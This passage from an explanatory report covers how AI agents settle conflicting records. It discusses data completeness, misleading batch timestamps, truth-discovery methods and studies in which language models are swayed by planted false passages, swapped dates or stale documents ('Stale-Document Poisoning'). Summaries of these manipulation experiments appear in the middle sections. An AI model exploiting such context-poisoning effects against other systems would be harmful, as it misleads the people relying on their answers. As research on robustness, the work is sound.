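| Stroke Register | 79.8% | 97.5% | 4,700 | 0.20 |
| Patient Register, all diagnoses | 86.4% | 84.2% | 630 | 0.14 |
| Patient Register, main diagnoses only | 73.7% | 88.0% | 870 | 0.26 |
| Stroke Register plus main diagnoses | 88.9% | 89.3% | 990 | 0.11 |

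The Patient Register included more of the true strokes but had 32 false entries, compared with 4 in the Stroke Register. An entry in the Stroke Register is therefore better evidence that someone had a stroke, while absence from the Patient Register is better evidence that they did not. Completeness and correctness don't always trade off, because the combined list did better than the full Patient Register on both. Varmdal and colleagues think the Stroke Register missed cases partly because it was new and many hospitals had not yet reported fully.

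These figures describe coverage, the share of all strokes that a register includes. Holmberg, Frick Bergström and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the Swedish Trauma Registry (SweTrau)*, looked instead at how many fields were filled in. They re-entered 48 variables from the charts of 120 injured patients and compared the results with the registry. Overall, the registry had 88.5% of the data filled in, and 85.8% of values matched exactly.

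Completeness and accuracy often differed for individual variables. Seven variables were less than 70% complete and seven were less than 70% accurate, but only time of injury was in both groups. Two injury severity scores matched in just 38.3% and 48.3% of cases, although neither was among the seven least complete variables. Base excess, a blood test result, was only 28.3% complete but was not among the seven least accurate.

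The severity scores require judgement, because the person entering them may have to work from a scan report that omits the size of an injury. Many of the disagreements were small. When Holmberg and colleagues asked only whether an injury was severe, the two sets of scores agreed 97.5% and 92.5% of the time.

Completeness and accuracy can also both be high. *Data quality audit of the arthroplasty clinical outcomes registry NSW* examined an Australian registry of joint replacements at two hospitals. Staff had filled in most forms completely, and accuracy was about 94% at one hospital and 96% at the other.

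### How fields get filled

Completeness suggests accuracy when it results from careful upkeep, because the same work makes a record both more complete and more accurate. For example, an employee who phones a customer for a missing address may also check the payment terms, and software that requires an invoice address before the first order may prompt someone to ask for it.

But a mandatory field can lead people to guess. Suppose clerks know the payment term for 60 of 100 customers and enter it correctly for 57 of them. If the software then requires a payment term to save a record, the clerks might accept the default of 30 days for the other 40, which is correct for 20 of them. Completeness rises from 60% to 100%, while the accuracy of the filled fields falls from 95% to 77%.

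A company can also fill thousands of blanks at once with purchased data, a practice called enrichment. The new values are only as accurate as that data and the matching that linked it to the customers. Wrong matches can also introduce errors in a merge, as with the two Hartleys. Filling blanks with statistical estimates, known as imputation, can help when calculating averages, but an estimated payment term does not show what a particular customer agreed to.

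An agent can sometimes tell from a log how a record came to be complete. If one job filled the same six fields for every customer on the same night, those fields are weak evidence that anyone took care over this customer's payment term. If different employees filled them after separate calls, the record is more likely to have been carefully maintained, although the agent would still want to know whether anyone checked the payment term.

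### Whether language models favour fuller text

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of whether models favour more complete text. They gave models a question and two passages that supported different answers, only one of which was right. One passage was about 100 words from Wikipedia, and the other was of similar length and written by a language model for the question.

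GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models answered correctly 70.8% to 94.6% of the time when the generated passage was right, but only 14.9% to 22.2% of the time when the Wikipedia passage was right, even though each had answered correctly when it saw that Wikipedia passage alone.

To measure the preference, Tan and colleagues defined:

**DiffGR = (ρgen − ρret) / (ρgen + ρret)**

Here ρgen is the share of answers that match the generated passage, and ρret is the share that match the retrieved one. The score is 1 if a model always follows the generated passage and −1 if it always follows the retrieved one. In one test, the retrieved passage was always right, so the ideal score was −1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.68, following the generated passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%. The model's own memory doesn't explain this, because the test used only questions where its remembered answer differed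 from both passages.

Completeness explained part of the preference. Retrieval systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, so a retrieved passage may start or stop mid-explanation. The researchers had the models write longer passages and cut them the same way, then compared them with passages written to the right length. All the versions were of similar length and matched the question about equally well. The table shows DiffGR on two question sets, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA.

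| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, NQ | Llama 2 13B, NQ | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cut at any point | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Broken sentences made little difference, but an unfinished passage usually lost much of its advantage. Every score stayed above zero, so completeness only partly explained the models' preference. The generated passages also tended to repeat more of the question's wording, and the preference grew as this overlap increased. The cut passages were the openings of longer texts, so they may have been less focused on the answer.

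Newer studies suggest that relevant detail matters more consistently than length. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Every model became more likely to give the false answer when they replaced the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The median increase in probability was 19 percentage points, and the largest was 57.

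Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells raised Pythia 2.8B's share of false answers from 29% to 93%, but similar text reduced reliance on the false statement by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral-3 models. This experiment tested conflicts between a statement and a model's memory, not between two records.

Other tests also found no general preference for length. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) gave three open-weight models Wikipedia articles in two languages and found little evidence that the articles' relative length drove the models' preferences. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four of five reward models, which score answers during training, were better at identifying a correct answer when it was concise than when it was verbose.

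None of these studies varied the number of filled fields in a structured record while keeping the disputed value the same. They therefore do not show whether an agent would trust the database's 30 more because the record also has a telephone number and an address. Adding those fields to the contract, or removing them from the database, would test this directly.

### When the most complete record is the right choice

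Microsoft's default merge rule keeps the row with the most filled columns, which is the database row in the running example. The rule makes most sense when a blank would make a record useless. Suppose a supplier wants to post a brochure to 1,000 customers. The fullest records have an address for every customer, and 90% of these (900) are right. A more reliable source has only 600 addresses, of which 98% (588) are right.

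With the fullest records, 900 brochures arrive and 100 go astray, compared with 588 and 12 with the more reliable source. Using the fullest records means 312 more deliveries and 88 more mistakes, so they are the better choice unless a mistake does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a delivery does good. A misdirected brochure probably doesn't do that much harm, but a misdirected letter containing bank details might.

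Keeping a whole row also avoids some errors that come from mixing sources, such as an address with the street from one town and the postcode from another. If a company has checked a sample and found that its fuller records are more accurate on the field in question, it has reason to prefer them when it knows nothing about their origin.

The rule is weak because it counts every field equally, including those irrelevant to the task. A better version would count only the fields the task needs, so a record without a telephone number would not rank lower when the task is posting a brochure. Even then, choosing records for completeness can skew an analysis. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* calls selecting patients for complete data "a logical strategy" but warns that it tends to select too many people in poor health.

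The rule has no such advantage for the payment term, because both the contract and the database have a value. An agent that chose the fuller record would be choosing between 60 and 30 based on which record also had an address and a telephone number. If the agent needs a full customer record, it can take the payment term from the contract and the telephone number from the database.

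## What recency does and does not show

The database record in the running example has a newer date than the contract, but that date comes from a batch job and may have nothing to do with the payment term.

### Four kinds of date

A value can have at least four dates:

- **When it became true.** The 60-day term took effect when both parties signed the contract in 2024.
- **When someone last checked it.** A check compares the value with the agreement itself, or asks someone who knows, such as the customer.
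- **When a system first stored it.** For the database's 30, this is the day the clerk typed it.
- **When anything last touched the record.** A program may rewrite a whole row to change one field, or move a file without changing its contents.

Suppose a clerk mistakenly entered a payment term of 30 days in 2024. A nightly job recalculates each customer's credit limit and saves the whole row, so the row gets a new date every night even though nobody has looked at the payment term for two years. The help-desk and reporting systems then copy the row along with its date. The mistake will look less than a day old every morning for as long as the job runs.

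Profisee, a vendor of data-management software, warns that nightly batch runs can make a most-recent survivorship rule unreliable in this way. Web pages have a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note that most page updates are minor edits, such as typo fixes, which still reset the "last updated" date.

An agent can often spot a batch job because thousands of unrelated rows have timestamps within the same few minutes. A log of changes to each field is more useful, since it would show that the payment term last changed in 2024.

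### How quickly a value goes out of date

Even a genuine date matters only if the fact might have changed since then. A simple model gives the chance that a value is still right:

**A × exp(−rate × years)**

A is the chance that the value was right when someone last checked it, the rate is the average number of times the fact changes per year, and the years are counted from that check. The exponential term is the chance that the fact has not changed since then, assuming changes happen at random and at a steady rate.

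| Changes per year | Accuracy 0.98, checked two years ago | Accuracy 0.75, checked yesterday | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 × exp(−0.2) = 0.80 | 0.75 | Older |
| 0.5 | 0.98 × exp(−1) = 0.36 | 0.75 | Newer |

The older source is more likely to be correct until rate × years reaches ln(0.98/0.75), or about 0.27. That takes 2.7 years at a rate of 0.1 per year, but only about six months at a rate of 0.5. For a fact that never changes, such as a place of birth, the older source is always more likely to be correct. Each year of age lowers the logarithm of the probability that a value is correct by the rate, so recency deserves weight in proportion to how fast the fact changes.

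A company can estimate the rate from its own history. If 200 customers changed their payment terms a total of 60 times in three years, the rate is 60/600, or 0.1 changes per customer per year.

Using the wrong date can reverse the result. Suppose the contract had a 0.95 chance of being right at signing, the database had a 0.7 chance when the clerk typed the value, and payment terms change at a rate of 0.2 a year. Both values are two years old, so recency favours neither, and the chance of being right is now 0.64 for the contract and 0.47 for the database. An agent that treated last night's timestamp as a check of the value would leave the database at 0.70 and prefer its 30 days.

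A must be the accuracy at the time of the check. If the finance team measures the database against the terms in force today, the result already reflects values that have gone out of date, so applying the formula would count their age twice.

An agent can also replace the general rate with evidence about the particular customer. In the earlier example, an empty search of the archive lowered the chance of an amendment from 20% to about 2%, which would raise the contract's chance of still being right from 0.76 to 0.93. Such a search also helps where the steady rate is unrealistic, as with contracts that usually change only at renewal.

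### Truth discovery for changing values

ACCU cannot tell an outdated value from a mistake, because it assumes that true values don't change. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (2009), separated three reasons why a source's current data might be wrong. It may miss changes, enter wrong values, or update slowly. Their method scores each source on all three:

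- **Coverage** is the share of its opportunities to correct a value that a source takes. This differs from the meaning used earlier.
- **Exactness** is one minus the share of its opportunities to introduce a wrong value that a source takes.
- **Freshness** is the share of its correct updates that it makes within a given time.

The method counts opportunities by dividing an item's history at every change in the true value and every update by the source. In one invented example, the computer scientist David DeWitt works at Wisconsin until 2008, then moves to Microsoft Research. A source lists him at the University of Washington in 2003, removes the entry in 2005, and lists him at Wisconsin in 2007.

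| Period | What the source has at the start | True employer | How the period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2003 | Nothing | Wisconsin | Wrong update |
| 2003–2005 | Washington | Wisconsin | Wrong update |
| 2005–2007 | Nothing | Wisconsin | Correct update |
| 2007–2008 | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | DeWitt changes jobs |
| From 2008 | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | No update |

The source lacks the right value at the start of four of the five periods and is corrected in one of them, so its coverage for this item is 1/4. It makes a wrong update in two of the five periods, so its exactness is 3/5. Its one correct update took two years, so its freshness is 0 with a one-year limit and 1 with a two-year limit.

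Dong and colleagues also tracked Manhattan restaurants on 12 websites every week from January to March 2009. Of 5,269 restaurants, 280 had recently closed.

| Website | Coverage | Exactness | Freshness | Closed restaurants still listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MenuPages | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 35 |
| ActiveDiner | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 81 |
| TasteSpace | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 123 |

ActiveDiner and TasteSpace caught the same share of changes and made few errors, but TasteSpace was much slower. ActiveDiner was the fastest of the three sites but still listed more closed restaurants than MenuPages. This is possible because freshness counts only the changes that a site catches. The researchers used their own method to work out which restaurants had closed, so these scores partly depend on that method.

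How fresh a source is depends on how freshness is defined. The truth discovery survey by Li and colleagues describes it as how often a source provides updates. The customer database would score very high by that measure, because its batch job runs every night. Under the 2009 definition, the job would not raise the database's freshness unless it corrected a value.

Update histories also help to detect copying. A source that repeatedly makes the same updates as another, but later, may be copying or may just be slow. The 2009 method accounts for each source's usual speed when distinguishing the two, and allows a source to start or stop copying over time. It can also handle sources that collect changes and publish them in a batch.

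Numbers that change continuously need a different approach. *On the Discovery of Evolving Truth* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2015) studies weather forecasts, stock data and flight times. Its method weights each source by roughly the number of values the source has given divided by the sum of its squared errors, and updates both totals as new data arrive. A smoothing factor is included because tomorrow's temperature is usually close to today's, and a decay factor gives less weight to a source's older errors. Smoothing would not suit a payment term, which can jump from 60 days to 30 overnight.

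Both methods require each source's past values. If the customer database overwrites its rows and keeps no history, an agent cannot use it to estimate how quickly the database records changes.

### Whether models consider how changeable a fact is

A language model could apply the idea behind the decay formula without doing the calculation, by giving a new value more weight when the fact often changes. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested this with 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as which team an athlete plays for, and a similar number of stable facts, such as where someone was born.

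The researchers gave each model a short passage and focused on two situations. In one, the passage contradicted a stable fact, so a model that knew the fact should have rejected the passage. In the other, the passage correctly reported a recent change, so the model should have accepted it over its outdated memory.

The models mostly gave the passage's answer, whether it was false or correct. Qwen-3-8B gave the false answer for 87.2% of the stable facts and the correct new answer for 80.5% of the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest reasoning model tested, gave the false answer for 57.8% and the correct new answer for 63.7%. Gaps in the models' knowledge explain some of the false answers, since even GPT-OSS-120B answered only 57% of the stable facts correctly without a passage. However, models gave the passage's answer about as often whether or not they had answered correctly without it.

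Wallat and colleagues then used another model to examine the written reasoning for 1,000 questions of each kind. That model scored each step separately, so the percentages don't have to fall from one row to the next.

| Step in the written reasoning | Qwen-3-8B, stable fact | Qwen-3-8B, changed fact | GPT-OSS-120B, stable fact | GPT-OSS-120B, changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a conflict with its memory | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
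| Judged whether the fact could change | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Used that judgement | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B usually identified how changeable a fact was, but used this mainly as a reason to accept new information. It rarely rejected a false passage because it contradicted a stable fact, though doing so would have kept it from being misled.

Asking the models to consider whether the answer changes over time had the same one-sided effect. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 74.5% on changed facts, but only from 33.6% to 33.9% on stable ones. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer, so the table is weaker evidence than the answers themselves.

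The study tested a passage against a model's memory, not two records against each other. Still, it suggests that an agent could know payment terms rarely change and fail to use that knowledge when it sees a recent date beside the 30.

### Recency against stated reliability

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) directly compared recency with other signals. They generated artificial histories of a risk score between 0 and 1, with one reading a minute, and asked models whether the next reading would be above or below 0.5. Each prompt contained two pieces of evidence that supported opposite answers. They tested seven small open-weight models: four sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

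| Setting | Difference between the two pieces of evidence | Correct evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One is a text summary, the other a list of numbers | Each in turn | Qwen3 favoured numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on text |
| Recency | They cover different periods | Always the newer | Models followed recency more consistently than any other signal |
| Reliability | One has missing numbers or a note about corrupted data | Always the undamaged one | Most models lost more accuracy than in the recency setting |
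| Forecast | An outside tool's forecast contradicts the observations | Always the observations | Accuracy fell the most, often to near zero for Qwen3 and Gemma when the observations came first |

The models did very well when they saw only the correct evidence, so most of their errors came from choosing the wrong side. In the format setting, some larger Qwen3 models scored below 50%, worse than guessing, when the text was right and the numbers were wrong. The models' choices also depended on irrelevant details. Changing the order or labels of the answer options moved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points on conflicts, but by only about one point when it saw a single piece of evidence.

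A model that always picked the newest date would score 100% on the recency test, because the newer evidence in it is always right. The result therefore doesn't show good judgement about dates. Recent readings are also better evidence for predicting the next minute, but a more recent record isn't better evidence of a payment term, which stays fixed until someone amends it.

The reliability setting has a similar problem. The researchers made numbers unreliable by deleting half of them, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring the evidence without gaps. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish judging reliability from preferring fuller records.

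Some of the models' errors in this setting may be reasonable. In one example prompt, four of eight readings are missing and the other four are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16. The intact text summary describes a high level, so the correct answer is "high". But deleting readings does not make the remaining ones wrong, so a careful person might well answer "low". Missing readings are a weak sign of unreliability, which may partly explain why the models follow recency more consistently than reliability.

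### Changing only the date

Other studies kept the text the same and changed only a date. Fang and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, to rank 100 search results by relevance. They then added invented publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top result to 2025 for the last, and asked for a new ranking. The average date of the top ten results was 0.8 to 4.8 years newer in the new ranking, depending on the model and the question set.

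The shift toward newer dates in the top ten probably overstates the preference for them. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so bringing in any other result would make them newer on average. Results 11 to 20 could have become older or newer, and they also became newer on average in all seven models, which is better evidence of a real preference.

In a second test, Fang and colleagues showed four open models pairs of equally relevant passages. They added the date 1980 to the passage each model had preferred and 2025 to the other. The models reversed their choice in 9% to 25% of pairs. Some of these reversals may come from adding any text at all, since the test never gave both passages the same date.

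*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) reports a tighter test. Models received two versions of a Wikipedia page, each labelled with the date an editor saved it and the date someone collected a copy. For example, an August 2024 version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a July 2025 version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on 16 July 2025, after both versions were saved, so the newer version has the right answer regardless of when it was collected.

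The researchers then swapped the two collection dates and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B on 595 pages.

| Collection date of the older version | Collection date of the newer version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One day after the date in the question | Same date as in the question | 77.1% |
| Same date as in the question | One day after the date in the question | 28.3% |

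Swapping the two versions' collection dates lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points across five open-weight models. The models seem to have favoured the version whose collection date matched the date in the question. The swap had much less effect when both collection dates were months after that date. A preference for the latest collection date can't explain the drop, because the older version had the earlier collection date when the models wrongly chose it.

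Telling the models to ignore collection dates hardly helped, but reasoning did. In a separate test on 128 pages, reasoning reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30 to 11 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on those pages, too little to distinguish from chance. The running example could mislead a model in a similar way, because the employee wants today's payment term and the batch job's date is almost the same as today's. A weaker open model could easily choose the payment term of 30 for that reason, but the strongest recent models probably would not.

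In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested the opposite case, in which a date should change the answer. They collected official guidance that was later withdrawn or replaced. For example, US courts generally deferred to federal agencies under the Chevron doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. For 50 such reversals, they showed four open models the old guidance and dated the question either before or after the change.

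Changing that date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also gave the date the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the end date appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a table. The two smaller models improved less.

In the experiments, dates therefore changed answers when they should not have, and mostly failed to change them when they should have. One explanation is that these models respond to whether a date looks new or matches the question, but don't reliably work out whether the value still applies. For the contract, a note such as "agreed in 2024, no amendment found as of today" should help an agent more than the year alone.

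Ranking documents by date before a model sees them has a similar weakness. Ahmed and colleagues found that when dates were accurate, ranking by relevance and recency led outdated documents to overturn fewer correct answers, a reduction of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. But wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top, and the nightly job in the running example produces this kind of wrong date.

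### The order of the prompt

A value's position in the prompt is separate from its date, although the newest entry usually comes last in conversations and logs. In all four of Carletti and colleagues' settings, models generally did better when the correct evidence came last. This happened even in the format setting, where both pieces of evidence covered the same period, so position had an effect apart from date.

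Models don't always use the last value they are given. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a series of updates to the same item and asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on long prompts without updates but did worse as old values accumulated, and 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right item.

Repeating an old value near the question made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to answer with it, even when the reminder clearly said the value was out of date. Moving such a reminder closer to the question, while keeping the messages themselves the same, raised the model's rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either order.

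Newer models can still fail when the history is complicated. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, each moving items between slots, and asked models what a particular slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although Opus ran out of space on nine. Both answered all 40 correctly when they saw only the final state, so the difficulty was in tracking the changes.

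*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that two open Qwen models became less accurate as they received more retrieved text, even when that text included the latest statement. The paper suggests that memory systems should mark replaced facts as inactive.

In the running example, an agent that reads the contract first and the three other records afterwards sees 30 last and most often. It can test whether position affects its answer by asking the same question with the records in reverse order. If the answer changes, the order influenced it, and the agent should look again at when each value was agreed or last checked.

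## How agents find the right record and act on a conflict

Most of the experiments on source labels and dates gave models the conflicting records, but in practice an agent has to find them. Before it can tell the finance employee the payment term, it has to notice that the records disagree, look for evidence of where each value came from, and either choose a value or ask someone. It then has to decide what to tell the employee and whether to correct the database.

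### Noticing the conflict

An agent that stops after one record can't notice a conflict. If it queries the customer database first, it gets a plausible value of 30 from a complete record, with no hint that it should open the contract. This is another reason to start with the authoritative source.

An agent that relies on stored memories can miss a conflict if its memory system kept only one of two competing claims, because it then has no reason to doubt that claim. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 conflicts in the lives of 40 fictional people. They wrote the conflicting facts into long series of conversations and ran four memory systems on them. Letta kept everything needed to recognize the conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%.

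A program can directly compare the values in a structured field, such as a payment term, with almost no computation. Comparing passages of text is harder. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the conflicts in TANGLE.

A language model can compare texts more reliably, but checking every pair is expensive, and five documents already make ten pairs. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each pair to a small classifier and called the language model only when the classifier's confidence was below 0.7. This was 90.8% accurate, compared with 95.1% when the language model checked every pair, and cost 62% less. Without any conflict detection, the share of correct final answers fell from 71.4% to 54.8%.

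### Looking for evidence of origin

In September 2026, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested whether agents could find out which record a company relies on. They combined six models with two agent programs, only one of which could run code. Each of the 12 resulting agents answered eight questions three times. Three of the questions involved several similar records:

| Question | Evidence in the company's systems | Correct runs |
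|---|---|---|
| Which of two amounts for a deal is in the sales forecast? | A property on the HubSpot record identifies Salesforce as the system of record | 7 of 36 |
| Which engineer has the most open tasks on the product roadmap? | One of two roadmap projects stopped changing on a particular day | 0 of 36 |
| Which renewal offer did the customer sign? | Only one offer's price was still valid on the signing date | 1 of 36 |

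Claude Fable 5.1 found the right amount in all six runs, and GPT-6 Astra found it once. No other model found it, although the evidence was stated explicitly on one of the two records.

On the other two questions, where the evidence was indirect, the agents answered correctly in only one of 72 runs. The paper's abstract gives the total as 84, but the results section gives 72, which matches 12 agents answering two questions three times each.

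The strongest agents searched least on these two questions. The four agents that used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra averaged 7 to 17 tool calls on them, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six questions. These agents never abstained. They may have stopped searching once they found a plausible value, but Gruenbaum and colleagues could not confirm this because their result files did not include the answers or the tool calls.

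Running code didn't help these two models. GPT-6 Astra was correct in 13 of its 24 runs without code and 12 with it. On ordinary questions, whose rules were all written down, code had raised its score from 8 to 24 out of 27. A script can read thousands of records, but the agent still has to work out which ones the company relies on.

Even a contract record can be incomplete. In another question, the record for one customer lists a service credit of 0%, but on a recorded call an employee promised a credit of five percentage points for every month the customer had opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The agents calculated the credit correctly in 10 of 36 runs. A change to the payment term could also be in a call or an email, so an agent that searches only the contract archive might miss it.

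The researchers work at Eon, the company that develops the benchmark, and they tested the agents on only one generated company. They also marked every abstention as wrong and did not measure how well people do on the same questions. With 24 runs per agent, most differences between agents could be due to chance. The near-total failure on the two indirect questions is much harder to attribute to chance, although other indirect questions might be easier.

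Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written store of facts that employees learn in their first weeks, such as which system holds the committed amount, but they have not yet tested this. In the supplier case, one line stating that signed contracts settle payment terms would mean the agent doesn't have to infer it.

### Learning how each source errs

Once an agent has the records and what it could find about their origin, one way to choose between them is to train a separate program, a resolver, on cases with known answers. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, did this with 480 synthetic people. Each person had five sources covering a month of their life: a profile, a planner, daily self-reports, an activity log and a device log.

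The resolver estimates how often each source gives each value when the truth is known, so it can use a biased source without taking its records at face value. In this invented example, a planner lists exercise as "often" and a device log lists it as "rarely". The three possible answers start out equally likely.

| True answer | Chance that the planner has "often" | Chance that the device has "rarely" | Product | Probability |
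|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Sometimes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Often | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The resolver answers "sometimes", which neither source gave, because the planner tends to overstate exercise and the device tends to miss it.

The best trained resolver was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best prompted language model. Always using the best single source for each question scored 77.3%, and a majority vote scored about 69%. Reading the source texts accounted for little of the gap between the resolver and the language models, since GPT-5.4 scored only 71.4% when given the same structured values as the resolver.

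The resolver had the advantage of learning from 216 people with known answers in each version of the data. Describing the sources' biases to the language models raised their scores by only 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points. A few worked examples raised GPT-5.4's score by 6.5 points in one test, but the model still trailed the resolver. The biases were synthetic and regular, so a resolver might do worse on real people, whose habits and devices change.

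This approach would suit payment terms if the supplier had verified enough of them. Suppose the database lists 30 for 98% of customers whose true term is 30, but also for 45% of those whose true term is 60, because clerks leave the default in place. An entry of 30 then favours 30 over 60 by only about 2 to 1 (0.98/0.45), while an entry of 60 favours 60 by about 28 to 1 (0.55/0.02). A single accuracy score for the database would hide this difference.

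### Fixed rules for each kind of source

A company without verified examples can write the rules itself. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents in which a language model extracts facts, but fixed rules decide which value is current. User messages, tool results and code changes have a trust level of 3, documents have 2, and the agent's own messages have 1.

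| New claim | What the rules do |
|---|---|
| Same value as the current one | Add the new source to the value's history |
| Different value from a source with equal or higher trust | End the old value's period and start the new one |
| Different value from a less trusted source | Store it as disputed and never show it to the model |
| No current value, trust level 2 or 3 | Accept it |
| No current value, trust level 1 | Hold it until a more trusted source gives a value |

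For example, a user reports that a service runs on PostgreSQL 14, and an old document gives version 12. Under the rules, the agent stores 12 as disputed. When a migration log later shows version 16, 16 replaces 14, but the agent can still look up which version the service ran before the migration.

The full system, which can also search past conversations, answered 91.1% of questions correctly on held-out data, compared with 83.3% for a model that read the whole history. However, Islam and colleagues generated the test data using the same assumptions about trust as the system's policy. Only documents and the agent's own messages ever contradicted the truth, so the test shows that the system followed its policy but doesn't establish whether the policy is right.

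They also describe how the policy fails. A newer, correct document cannot replace an older statement from the user, and a wrong tool result can replace one. Both problems could affect the payment term. A database query is a tool result, with a trust level of 3, and the contract is a document, with a level of 2, so the memory would keep the database's 30 as the current value and store the contract's 60 as disputed. To avoid this, the supplier would have to rank the contract above the database for payment terms.

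### Weighting several criteria

For each conflict, ConflictRAG instead uses a language model to score each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. It then weights these criteria and picks the document closest to an ideal document with the best score on every criterion.

The system calculates the weights from entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. For each criterion, it divides each document's score by the total to get a share, p. With m documents, the entropy is E = −Σ p ln(p) / ln(m), and the criterion's weight is proportional to 1 − E. If every document has the same score, E is 1 and the criterion gets no weight. Its weight increases as the scores become more unequal.

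Here are invented scores for the contract and the database, using only two of the criteria:

| Criterion | Contract | Database | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Recency | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

The database wins easily because recency gets 95% of the weight. If the nightly job had not run, both records would date from 2024 and have the same recency score, so recency would get no weight and the contract would win. The job therefore changes the answer without adding any evidence about the payment term.

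This happens because the formula doesn't account for which document is correct. It gives a criterion a high weight when the documents' scores differ widely, whether or not the correct document scores higher. Swapping the two recency scores would leave the weight at 0.95. Assigning scores of 1 and 0 by coin toss would produce the highest possible weight.

The method still picked the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts with human labels, compared with 71.2% with equal weights and 78.3% when a language model chose directly. Authority and recency had the largest weights, so on these questions the criteria that varied most were probably also informative. Wang and colleagues did not compare the method with weights fitted to known answers, so their results don't show how much accuracy it loses by setting weights without those answers.

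### When to ask instead of answering

Whichever method an agent uses, it sometimes does better to ask. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* suggests weighing the harm from errors against the harm from abstaining, an approach that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970.

Let p be the probability that the agent's best answer is right. If a wrong answer costs E and asking costs A, answering has an expected cost of (1−p) × E. The agent should answer when this is less than A, which means when:

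**p > 1 − A/E**

Suppose a wrong payment term costs the supplier £100 on average, and asking the account manager costs £10 of staff time. The threshold is 1 − 10/100, or 0.90. The probabilities in the table come from the earlier calculations.

| What the agent has found | Probability of 60 days | Expected cost of answering 60 | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems copy the database | 0.85 | £15 | £10 | Ask |
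| The clerk also copied the term from the contract | 0.95 | £5 | £10 | Answer |

The agent can use the same reasoning to decide whether to keep searching. Suppose its probability is 0.85 and it can check the database's entry log for £1. There is an 80% chance that the log shows the clerk copied the contract, which raises the probability to 0.95. Otherwise, the probability falls to 0.45 and the agent asks. The expected cost is 1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = £7, which is £3 less than asking straight away, so the agent should check the log first.

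The person asked may also be wrong. If the account manager gives the wrong term 3% of the time, asking costs £10 plus 3% of £100, or £13, and the threshold falls to 0.87. An agent gains little by asking someone who would only check the same database.

Some mistakes also cost more than others. If the supplier wrongly uses 30 days, it may chase a customer whose payment isn't due. If it wrongly uses 60, it gets its money a month late. Suppose the first error costs £100 and the second £20. If 60 has a 0.85 probability of being correct, answering 60 has an expected cost of 0.15 × £20 = £3, so the agent should answer without asking.

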